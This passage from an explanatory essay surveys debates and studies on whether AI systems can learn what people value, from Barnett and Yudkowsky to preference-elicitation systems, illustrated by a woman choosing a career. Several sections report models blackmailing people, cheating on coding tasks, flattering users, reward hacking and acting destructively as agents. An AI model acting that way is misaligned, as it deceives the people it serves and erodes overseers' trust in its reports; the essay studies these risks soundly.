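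Unlike the genie or the broom, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually did what people meant, even when that differed slightly from what they had said. It also gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett took this as evidence that one part of the problem was easier than Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested.

Barnett did not accuse the people he was criticizing of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or keep quiet, so its understanding could be useless to anyone else. He was interested in a function that people can use, one that takes a description of any outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. In principle, an engineer could connect this function to a system that searches for the best outcome. He thought GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, since anyone could question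 it and read the answers.

His standard was the judgement of an ordinary person. He considered this fair because any ordinary person knows that the mother in the story should come out alive, and the story requires no better judgement than that.

Mara's system lacked a rule for ranking the openings it found, and Barnett's function seems to provide one. The system could describe each job to a language model and ask how good the job would be.

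### How well models judge ordinary cases

GPT-4 has since been superseded, and there is now better evidence for Barnett's premise than he had. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used a survey in which 555 Americans rated the appropriateness of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked four models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant did, and three models from later in 2025 each came closer than at least 96% of participants.

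The comparison was slightly unfair to the people, who had given their own opinions while the models tried to guess the average opinion. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, corrected this by asking 320 people to estimate the average too. The models still clearly outperformed the average person.

However, the models made surprisingly similar mistakes. Three of the four models in the first study rated reading in church much less acceptable than Americans do, perhaps because they didn't account for people reading hymns and prayers there. All four underestimated how acceptable Americans find mumbling at the cinema, even though it is one of the most considerate ways to talk during a film. The follow-up found that combining several models' estimates barely improved them, whereas combining people's estimates helped a great deal because people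 err in different directions. Combining estimates from people and models worked best. If Mara checks one model's advice against another's, the comparison will reveal fewer mistakes than she might expect.

Models also do well on harder moral cases. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes tests on 1,000 short written cases. The models were better than people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features, and irrelevant detail hardly distracted them. On an earlier benchmark, which marked models' moral analyses against criteria written by philosophers, the best models scored only 60–70%. When Lazar's group gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria, scores rose as high as 89%. Ambiguities in the philosophers' criteria explained part of the earlier low scores. Lazar thinks today's models probably reason about moral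 questions better than the median person.

So Barnett's premise holds for written cases, by the standard he chose. But Mara's difficulty is that she cannot summarize her situation in 500 words, and Lazar observes that whoever writes such a summary has already noticed most of what matters in the situation.

The word "any" in "any outcome" is also a problem, because a function that ranks every outcome has to be consistent, and Lazar's group found that models are only fairly consistent. The researchers took 100 statements about outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, every version clearly better than the one before. The models' choices matched the intended order about 97% of the time. The researchers then made the models choose between each version and unrelated outcomes. If a model's values are coherent, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one. On this measure the best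 models scored between 70% and 80%. A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, scored 10%. A system like this could rank a twenty-minute commute above a forty-minute one for Mara, and still be more likely to give up the shorter commute than the longer one for a good pension.

Consistency matters more when a system searches for the best option than when it judges a single one. Suppose its function badly overrates one job opening in a hundred. If Mara asks about one opening, she will probably get a fair assessment. But among 10,000 openings, the function would overrate about 100, and a system that recommends the opening with the highest score is quite likely to pick one of those.

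People also differ in what they value. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The study used older models, including GPT-4o, so newer models may make smaller errors. Dolan mentions a mental health chatbot that might put individual boundaries ahead of family loyalty. A careers adviser with the same leaning would treat Mara's wish to stay near her father as an obstacle to a better job.

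### Knowing what is good and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because engineers would have to get something equally complicated into an AI's motives, which is a different and much harder task than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use them if it were possible, but a lack of good bearings is not the reason it can't be built.

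Others on his side explained why motives should be harder to get right than beliefs. If a system wrongly believes that Mara can drive to a job in ten minutes, the mistake will sooner or later cause a bad prediction, and training that rewards accurate prediction will correct it. If the system puts a recruiter's commission ahead of Mara's interests, its predictions can still be perfect, so the same training will not correct the fault. Another argument was that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. A model that can represent "what would be good for Mara" can also represent "what Mara would give five stars", and training may instil either as its goal.

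Barnett had already granted that GPT-4 might not care about anyone's values. He argued that there had been two problems, specifying a good objective and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier. He noted that Soares had drawn the two as separate arrows in a 2017 talk and worried about both. Soares recalled warning in his own paper that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. Both recollections can be true, and Barnett seems right that specification had been part of the worry.

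It is less clear whether the progress helps much. One critic remarked that an AI could always have phoned a stranger to ask what is good, and that nobody thought this solved the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow, lacks context and may be less capable than the AI, while a language model inside the system has access to all the system's information. That is a real advantage, provided the system consults the model and acts on its answers.

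The argument resumed in 2025, when Olle Häggström's *LLM knowledge of social norms* quoted an interview in which Yudkowsky compared ethics tests for AI with the examinations of imperial China. Those examinations promoted officials who could write persuasive essays about Confucian ethics, and so selected people who could tell what the examiners wanted to hear. Häggström applies the same distinction to the work of Strimling and colleagues, which measured whether models know social norms, not whether they follow them.

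Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that training shapes motives as well as answers. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably come to condemn it sincerely. They also object that a theory of hidden motives can explain away any good behaviour. Without specific evidence, it would be silly to think that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases of models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues consider these failings recognisably human, and so poor evidence that AI systems have alien drives.

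Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would not be enough for an AI to share most human desires. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human desire except the one for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day for ever. They do not expect this outcome, but use it to show how much harm one missing desire could do once an AI no longer needs people's agreement.

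The examination and the cookies both concern motives, which nobody can see. Conduct is easier to check, and the evidence is against inferring good behaviour from good answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that carry out tasks by themselves, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models act as agents. In stress tests, models that did well on tests of moral judgement acted destructively when they faced conflicting goals or social pressure.

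*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) offers a way to measure the gap between what a model judges to be right and what it does. Researchers ask a model, as an observer, whether an action is right, then make it the agent in the same situation and record what it does. For example, a model might say that a careers adviser should never invent qualifications for a client, but then invent some when its task is to get a client as many interviews as possible. According to the paper, whether a model acts on its own judgement is determined by post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If that is right, developers can work on closing the gap.

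Asking a model what it would do is not enough to establish how it will act. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks both whether it is right to report someone and "Do you report?", but the reply to the second question still only tells us what the model says it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring conduct from such replies. It points out the same problem in people, whose moral opinions about eating meat, for instance, correlate only weakly with what they eat.

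None of this shows that models have alien motives. Barnett and colleagues list sycophancy and *reward hacking* (scoring well by exploiting the way a task is scored) among the most plausible risks. Either would be enough to spoil the advice Mara gets. For example, a system could correctly predict that she would hate managing people and still praise her plan to become a manager, because users tend to reward praise.

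### Two meanings of "human values"

One participant in the 2023 debate suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". In this account, Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant what people would endorse after a very long process of reflection, with ideas and arguments that nobody has thought of yet. GPT-4 could report the first kind of values about as well as a random person could. Working out the second kind might take as much original thought as a scientific discovery, and the participant was unsure that the second idea was even coherent.

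This explains much of the disagreement. Soares agreed that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people's moral judgement but did not see why it mattered. He thought that no one's answers to ethical dilemmas, however good, contain the goals most worth giving a superintelligence. He thought an AI should instead be aimed indirectly at people's reflective judgement, and that small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could lead to large differences in the conclusions reached.

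Barnett replied that many useful tasks don't require so much. To cure cancer without killing the patients, an AI needs to know what nearly everyone would count as an acceptable cure, but it doesn't need to know humanity's ultimate values. He added that Yudkowsky himself had recommended building AI for limited tasks first. Barnett's reply is strong for tasks where people largely agree on what counts as success.

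The two meanings differ even for a limited task like finding Mara a job, which surely doesn't require anyone to settle the future of civilisation first. What she says on a Friday afternoon is an answer in the first sense. The second sense concerns whether she would stand by that answer after thinking it over for a month, and "happier" seems to require an answer she would stand by.

### What people want from work and what Mara wants

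A language model can help Mara a lot with the first kind of knowledge. It knows that people generally want decent pay, tolerable hours and colleagues they like, and that dreading Mondays for years is usually a bad sign. It won't conclude that she wants nothing and acts purely from habit, even though her behaviour fits that explanation. The text people write contains the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour, at least for cases where most people agree.

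Such knowledge can also fill gaps in what she has told the system. In the earlier example, her scores showed only that her weights for interest and free time add up to 10. Suppose a model has learned that people who change careers at her stage typically give interest a weight of 4 and free time a weight of 6. The fascinating job with long hours, rated 9 for interest and 3 for free time, then scores 54, and the duller one with free evenings, rated 4 and 9, scores 70. Knowledge of what people typically want serves the same purpose here as the penalty R in regularisation, but it is a much better basis for a guess than a rule about sums of squares.

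This is still a guess about Mara based on facts about other people. If her own weights are 8 and 2, the fascinating job scores higher, 78 to 50. A more accurate model of what people typically want would then recommend the wrong job with more confidence. More details about her would narrow the comparison to people more like her, and how well that can predict what an individual wants is partly an empirical question. If she has a goal and just hasn't stated it, she can also correct the guess once she sees it.

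If she has never decided between absorbing work and free evenings, she has no weights for the model to get right. The model might have learned that 60% of people who face her choice end up glad of the free evenings, and she might well want to hear that before making up her mind. But if the system uses the figure to rank the openings without telling her, it settles the trade-off for her according to the majority's preference.

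## The view that people form goals in conversation and an AI can help

A careers adviser might describe a few jobs to Mara, see how she reacts, and then describe others. The adviser probably wouldn't begin by working out what most people in her position prefer. Some researchers think an AI should help in much the same way. Drafts, contrasts and questions may help Mara decide what she wants.

### How goals take shape

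As Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment*, the American philosopher John Dewey thought that people form their goals while acting, not beforehand. He called these provisional goals "ends-in-view", which people adjust as they see what happens. Mara might take an evening course in bookkeeping to get away from claims, notice that she most enjoys explaining the exercises to the person next to her, and start to think about teaching. She did not have that goal when she enrolled, and she might never have formed it by thinking more at home.

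Donald Schön, who studied how architects and other professionals think, described something similar in design. Kim and colleagues draw on him and other researchers for the claim that people's understanding of a problem develops together with their solutions to it. The couple who want a house that feels right may like the idea of an open kitchen until they see it drawn and realise that each of them needs to be able to close a door, which changes the problem the architect has to solve.

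An assistant that only asks questions is not much use to people in this position. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, which affects what terrain the boots are safe on. The buyer cannot say what lug depth they want until someone explains this. For other features, explanations don't help and people need to see examples. People can usually answer questions about price or size without either.

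To test this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. People who had asked for examples then stated a preference in 85% of cases, and those who had asked for an explanation did so in 75%. This shows that examples and explanations help people give an answer, but the researchers counted anything a participant typed as a preference, so the study doesn't show whether people would give the same answer a week later.

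Showing people options also spares them the work of thinking up the right request. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool built on the principle that recognising something is easier than recalling it. A writer may not think to ask for a less deferential email until the tool offers deference as a setting. Questions are still useful, but *When and How to Ask* (2026), a preliminary study of conversational recommendation, found that no single way of asking suited every stage of a conversation. Early on, participants mostly preferred questions about general attributes to questions about particular items.

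### Elicitation, discovery and construction

Helping people "discover" what they want differs from helping them "construct" it, and both differ from elicitation. Supporters of this view often treat the first two as the same when they describe how an assistant helps.

*Elicitation* draws out an unstated goal, such as Mara's wish to stay in her father's town. In *discovery*, a person is already disposed to want something but doesn't recognise it until they see it. Mara might read about a job that involves visiting people at home and realise that she has missed talking to people face to face. In *construction*, the preference forms during the conversation. Mara might compare two jobs that appeal to her equally, talk herself into one, and end up really wanting it. If she had compared it with a different job, she might want something else.

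Other reasonable ways of holding the conversation should lead to the same goal if the system is eliciting or discovering it, but may not if Mara is constructing it. This is a useful test, but each conversation happens only once, so neither Mara nor the system sees how the others would have gone.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Cherep et al., 2026) is an unusually clean example of elicitation. The researchers took very detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and trained a language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user who could see the full description. The model was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. The researchers then asked 76 people to reproduce reference pictures with an image generator, in 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, people came closer to the pictures, answered fewer questions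 and took less time. The researchers could measure how close each result came because the participants had the right answer on the screen, whereas Mara has no reference picture of her future job to compare a result with.

It can be hard to tell whether an assistant is helping someone express an aim or form one, because in both cases the user picks an option they like. Ram and colleagues describe a system that writes four versions of a teaching dialogue so that an instructor can pick the one that matches an aim they already have. Another system generates characters, problems and solutions for a designer who starts with very little. Each choice determines what the system generates next, and the designer forms an aim while choosing.

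Ram and colleagues also found that designers almost never distinguish a tentative preference (a desire) from a firm commitment (an intention). People weigh a desire against their other desires, while an intention settles what they will do, and they tend not to reconsider it. If Mara says that teaching might be nice, a system that treats this as an intention could drop every other kind of job from its search, leaving her nothing to compare teaching with.

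### Which influences are acceptable

If Mara forms her goal while talking to an assistant, the assistant partly determines what she ends up wanting. Giving her what she wanted therefore doesn't justify what the assistant did. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and try to say which influences are acceptable.

They describe preferences as layered. Mara has passing wants, such as staying in bed on Monday, and practical goals, such as a higher salary. She has commitments that are part of who she is, such as looking after her father, and general values, such as security. Any of these can change, and Kanwal and Tran write the process as

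(x, θ, b) at time t + 1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at time t)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and b is the person's beliefs. The AI chooses an action a, and m is the way it presents information and options, which is mainly up to its designers. All five influence the world, the preferences and the beliefs at the next step. In the basic assistance game θ never changes, but here it can, so a system can raise its score by changing the person's preferences instead of satisfying them.

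Kanwal and Tran would therefore have the system improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

- Inner coherence: the system should not set the layers against one another. For instance, it should not push Mara into a job that pays for her father's care but leaves her no time to see him.
- Reflective endorsement: Mara should approve of how things went when she looks back, judging by the preferences she has then.
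- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. It should not encourage her to think that nobody over forty gets hired elsewhere.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open. It should suggest a day spent watching someone do the job before it suggests resigning.

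Some of these limits make up for weaknesses in others. A system could satisfy reflective endorsement by persuading Mara to love whichever job it found first, because she would later approve. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. It compares the preferences she is expected to have when using the system with those expected under a baseline, such as spending the same months with a human adviser. The gap must stay below a threshold at every step, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget.

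Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 shows how far Mara favours absorbing work over free evenings. If the system has moved her 2 points from the baseline after one week, 4 after two and 6 after three, it has used 12 points of its budget. Even if the system then stops influencing her, the formula adds another 6 points for every week the gap stays at 6. One good conversation with a lasting effect could therefore use up the budget, although people often want advice to have lasting effects.

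Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that much remains to be specified. They do not say how to measure conflict between layers or distance between preferences, how much of either to allow, or which baseline to use. A system can't observe θ or b directly, and they give no formula for the fifth limit. They also note that a baseline of leaving people alone would protect preferences shaped by addiction or discrimination. An engineer could not yet build their proposal, but Mara could use the five limits to criticise an assistant.

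### An interview with a language model

By 2023, language models could conduct a passable interview, and researchers began to test whether such interviews helped people say what they wanted. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called their approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They recruited 388 people and gave each five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid.

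Some participants talked to GPT-4, which invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. For the article topic, other groups labelled real articles instead. Every participant then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the interview, paragraph or labels to estimate how likely the participant was to say yes to each. If GPT-4 estimated a 0.8 chance of yes, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when the participant said no. The main measure was how much this score improved over the five minutes, with more credit for early improvement.

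On this measure, interviews did better than written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the result on the ethics of stealing bread could be due to chance because there were too few participants. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, this is modest evidence that people convey more of their views to a good interviewer than they do by writing alone.

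The paragraphs about email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues conclude that people may not have a clear and complete understanding of their own preferences, especially on technical subjects. This participant may have forgotten about universities, in which case a follow-up question would have elicited the real rule, or may have had no rule until the example appeared. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Li and colleagues also found no sign that interviews shifted people's judgements, but they compared only group averages, in which opposite shifts would cancel out.

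GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how much each answer would help. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) adds that calculation. A language model lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news articles, and a program keeps many guesses about how much weight the reader gives each one. The program then picks the comparison whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about those weights.

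Suppose Mara prefers absorbing work in half of the program's guesses and free evenings in the other half. A question that separates the two groups provides one bit of information. If she wants a pension in every guess, asking about pensions provides none. In experiments with about 40 people per condition, questions chosen this way led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 chose unaided. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) reports good results from a similar approach to choosing investments, though only with simulated investors.

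This is an efficient way to find out about an unstated goal. But if Mara hasn't formed her goal yet, the most informative question for the program to ask, because it can't predict her answer, may well be one she has never settled. When she picks an option, the program will still record a full bit of information.

### A system that lets people reconsider

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system designed to let people change their minds. The system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, helps someone define a value such as respect and then judges behaviour by that definition. In the paper's first study, 21 participants watched a blue character gather apples on a small grid divided into four orchards with different owners, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully.

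The system works in two loops. In the first, it sorts recordings of the character's behaviour into groups and shows the participant a typical recording from each. The participant says whether the behaviour is respectful and why. The system then uses a language model to guess which features the participant is relying on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard, and to suggest others, such as whether it clears away garbage before taking apples. The participant explains why each feature does or doesn't matter. If this changes the participant's idea of respect, the loop starts again.

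The second loop begins once the participant's idea is stable. The language model estimates the probability p₁ that the participant would call a new recording respectful and the probability p₀ that they would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.9. The system asks about the recording with the highest uncertainty, adds the answer to its record and repeats this until the highest uncertainty is below a chosen threshold. To save time, the researchers allowed only one round of each loop in the experiments.

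Participants then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers compared the system's predictions with those of a version that showed examples but left out the reflective dialogue. The full system was right 68% of the time and the other version 59%, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, and the full system was right 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the other version. With so few participants, the true gain in the second study could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

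The dialogue helped most where people disagreed. Participants used twelve different features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance. In the driving study, where people agreed more, simple networks trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79% and easily beat the dialogue. The system ran on GPT-3.5, which is weak by 2026 standards, so a current model might do considerably better.

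It is less clear that participants were constructing anything. In interviews, several said their idea of respect began with simple boundaries and became more subtle, and some said the system's suggestions made them revise it. But Blair and colleagues record only seven of the 21 participants in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, as going round the first loop. They also report that the dialogue helped people whose opinions stayed the same. Some of the gain, perhaps most, may have come from people explaining their existing views better.

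### Learning when to show a draft

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no special training in helping people find out what they want. Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM to provide such training by rewarding a language model for helping a simulated user discover goals.

Each simulated user has a tree of hidden *intents*, running from general to specific. The top intent might be "includes an animal", with "includes a pet" below it and "includes a cat" below that. The researchers built the trees from finished stories, articles and drawings by having a language model list what each work contained and then make the list gradually vaguer. A simulated user starts with a few of the vaguest intents and can ask only for what they have discovered so far.

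Let I be the set of intents a user has discovered, and R(I) the undiscovered intents directly below them in the tree. After each message from the assistant, the set grows by this rule:

new I = old I + every intent in R(I) that the message asks about directly or satisfies

A near miss, meaning an option that is related to a hidden intent but doesn't match it, also helps by adding 0.25 to a running total for that intent. When the total passes a threshold, which varies randomly between intents, the user becomes dimly aware of the intent and can hint at it. Enough further near misses make the user fully aware of it. This part of the rule imitates how people sometimes find out what they want by seeing what they don't want.

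In the earlier personal essay example, the question about tone failed because it named no tone and so touched nothing in R(I). An overly emotional draft can help even if the user hates it, and so can a question that names a possibility, such as "Should the narrator hold something back?"

The assistant earns one point for each new intent it discovers and loses up to one point for a long message. In the main training runs, the penalty was 0.001 points for each token, or piece of a word, beyond 250. An assistant that discovers two intents with a 750-token message therefore earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points.

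Suppose a simulated Mara has one branch with three intents, from top to bottom: to get more interesting cases, to follow a case to its end, and to meet the people involved. At the start she knows only the first. The assistant asks what she means by "interesting", and she says she isn't sure, only that her cases all feel the same. The assistant gets no credit because she hasn't discovered either of the other two intents.

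The assistant then describes an ordinary week in three jobs. A fraud investigator spends a month on a single case, an underwriter prices unusual risks, and a lecturer trains new claims staff. Mara says the investigator's week appeals to her because she never finds out how her own cases end, so she has discovered the second intent. If the description took 450 tokens, the assistant earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

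Next, the assistant offers two versions of the investigator's job, one done by telephone and one in a team of analysts. Neither involves meeting claimants, but each is close enough to add 0.25. If Mara's threshold is 0.4, the total of 0.5 passes it, and she says she might want more contact with people somehow. The assistant then describes a loss adjuster, who visits homes after fires and floods to assess the damage. Mara recognises this as what she was trying to say, and the assistant earns another point.

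### Results with simulated and real users

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in this way. In story-writing, the best version of Qwen helped simulated users discover 45.2% of the intents that separated better models from worse ones, compared with 39.0% for the untrained model with instructions to help. The finished stories met 33.7% of the users' most specific requirements, up from 30.8%, so they still missed about two thirds. Training helped in most cases, but it did not improve Llama's results for technical articles at all.

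Differences in behaviour partly explain this. Without training or instructions, Qwen nearly always revised a single draft, even when the user was clearly unsure about it. When the researchers instructed Llama to help users discover their intents, it mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer, and it did worse than with no instructions. The most successful version of Qwen alternated between offering several options and developing one of them.

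The researchers then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the plain model and 72% for the model with instructions. If the groups were the same size, these percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model led the plain one by only one person. But its users finished sooner and were more satisfied early on. Some said it had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming.

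Larger models are not good at helping people form goals by default. Saracay and colleagues built a test in which simulated shoppers begin with only a few preferences and form others when an assistant asks, shows or explains the right thing. They tested five models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received a shopper's full preferences at the start, but when it had to help the shopper form them in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books.

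None of the five models explained a technical feature without being asked, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm things they had already said clearly. Some of these problems look easy to fix. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's brief item descriptions with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%. Later models may already do better.

### When there is no hidden answer

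The simulated Mara's tree was complete before the assistant wrote anything, so she would always end up wanting to meet claimants. A poor assistant could only slow her down, and no assistant could make her want to be a lecturer. DiscoverLLM therefore covers discovery but not construction. Saracay and colleagues argue in their title that assistants should help people construct preferences, but their simulated shoppers also have a fixed target, taken from something a real customer had bought or rated highly. By the definitions used here, these shoppers discover their preferences rather than construct them.

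The real Mara may have no such tree. If the assistant had begun with a park ranger's week instead of a fraud investigator's, she might have settled on outdoor work and been just as pleased. In a simulation, the assistant gets no reward for suggesting a wish that is not in the tree. With a real person, there is no tree to check, so we can't tell whether the assistant uncovered a wish or created it.

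DiscoverLLM also assumes that people never abandon an intent once they have discovered it. Mara might spend a day with a loss adjuster, find it unbearable to stand in other people's ruined kitchens, and give up the idea. Dewey thought ends-in-view normally develop this way, but the model rules it out. It also rules out a change of mind after a talk with her sister, because only the assistant's messages affect what a user discovers.

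Kim and colleagues checked the assumption against their 75 real conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, such as a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". This is somewhat reassuring for short writing tasks, but the researchers read only the conversations that a language model had flagged as possible reversals, so they may have missed some. The sessions also averaged only about fifteen minutes, whereas people have much more time to change their minds about a career.

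Researchers scored GATE and Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment against answers from real participants rather than invented users. However, agreement with those answers cannot show that a goal was well formed. Suppose Mara chose loss adjusting after careful thought, while another woman chose it because it was the last job the assistant described. If each rated fifty openings that same evening, a system might predict 48 of the ratings correctly for both of them. It would have learned what each woman currently says, but not whether she would say the same on Friday or whether a different conversation would have led her to a different choice.

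The problem is worse when the assistant may have influenced the answers. Blair and colleagues had participants label the scenarios after the dialogue. If a suggestion from the assistant changed someone's idea of respect, the change could appear both in the system's record of the conversation and in the labels the researchers compared it with. The system would then score well even if it had supplied the idea itself.

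Even without an assistant's suggestions, people's ratings of AI answers may not record settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies psychological research on preference construction to paid raters, and suggests that they may build preferences on the spot when a task is ambiguous or involves values. Their ratings may still be useful. The paper accepts that picking A over B in 75% of contexts can show a weak but real preference, which an AI could reasonably learn. If Mara would choose loss adjusting over teaching three times out of four, she might be glad to know it, but a system that has talked to her on only one evening can't tell her whether the figure is 75% or 50%.

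## The view that an AI should work out what people would want on reflection

A system that has talked to Mara on one evening has only what she said that evening as evidence of what she wants. The system might serve her better by acting on what she would say after a year of thought, with accurate information about every job open to her. Some researchers therefore propose that an AI should estimate and pursue people's *idealised* wants, meaning what they would want with more knowledge, time and reflection. People would then have to describe a process that produces the goal instead of writing down the goal itself, and most of the disagreement is about how to describe that process.

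### Fred and the diamond

The best-known version of this view is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. His *decision* is for box A, but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

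This case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the real Fred by one fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. That education could turn him into any of several different people, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

Yudkowsky uses three rough quantities to describe how far such a prediction can be trusted:

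- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Mara has a 30% chance of wanting to teach next year, depending on events nobody can foresee, her volition has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Mara would be muddled if she would resent any job with a manager and feel lost in any job without one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

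For everyday help, Yudkowsky recommends going only a short distance beyond what a person already wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. Yudkowsky thinks a very powerful AI calls for different precautions, since a genie that warns Fred that his wish will kill him, then grants it when he insists, has hardly helped him.

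### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition for a superintelligence acting on behalf of humanity. The superintelligence would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". "Coherent" means that it would act where the resulting wishes agree.

This view relies largely on people's wish to be better to rule out immoral goals. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, claiming Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing, and if he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

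The programmers specify a starting procedure and the minds it covers. The AI models those minds in as much detail as it needs, predicts how they would develop, including through contact with one another, and estimates where they would agree. Humanity's extrapolated volition may then replace the starting procedure with a better one, so the programmers don't have to get the first one exactly right.

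When preferences conflict, the AI should weigh how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Stopping something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the predictions diverge, the AI should leave options open. If they are too chaotic to use, it should call a programmer or shut down.

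While he was still writing, Yudkowsky began to worry that these rules would make it too hard for people to change the starting procedure, so he demoted them to suggestions for a later stage. He also refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. He admitted that if 80% of people were selfish on reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The most he would allow as a safeguard was a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and says only yes or no.

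He thought humanity's volition should set a few background rules, not optimise details of individual lives such as which job Mara should take. But her request raises the same difficulty on a small scale, and other versions of the idea start from a single person.

### A goal defined by a hypothetical deliberation

Yudkowsky called his definition poetic, and nobody could have programmed it. Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find out what is valuable, instead of specifying what is valuable.

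The definition starts with detailed recordings of one person's brain and picks out a mathematical model that explains them. It then describes a hypothetical world in which this person has unlimited computing power and plenty of time. They can make copies of themselves, bring in simulated colleagues and do whatever research they think they need. At the end they produce a number, and the real AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. They decide what the number depends on, and could, for instance, examine how the AI reasons and reward it accordingly.

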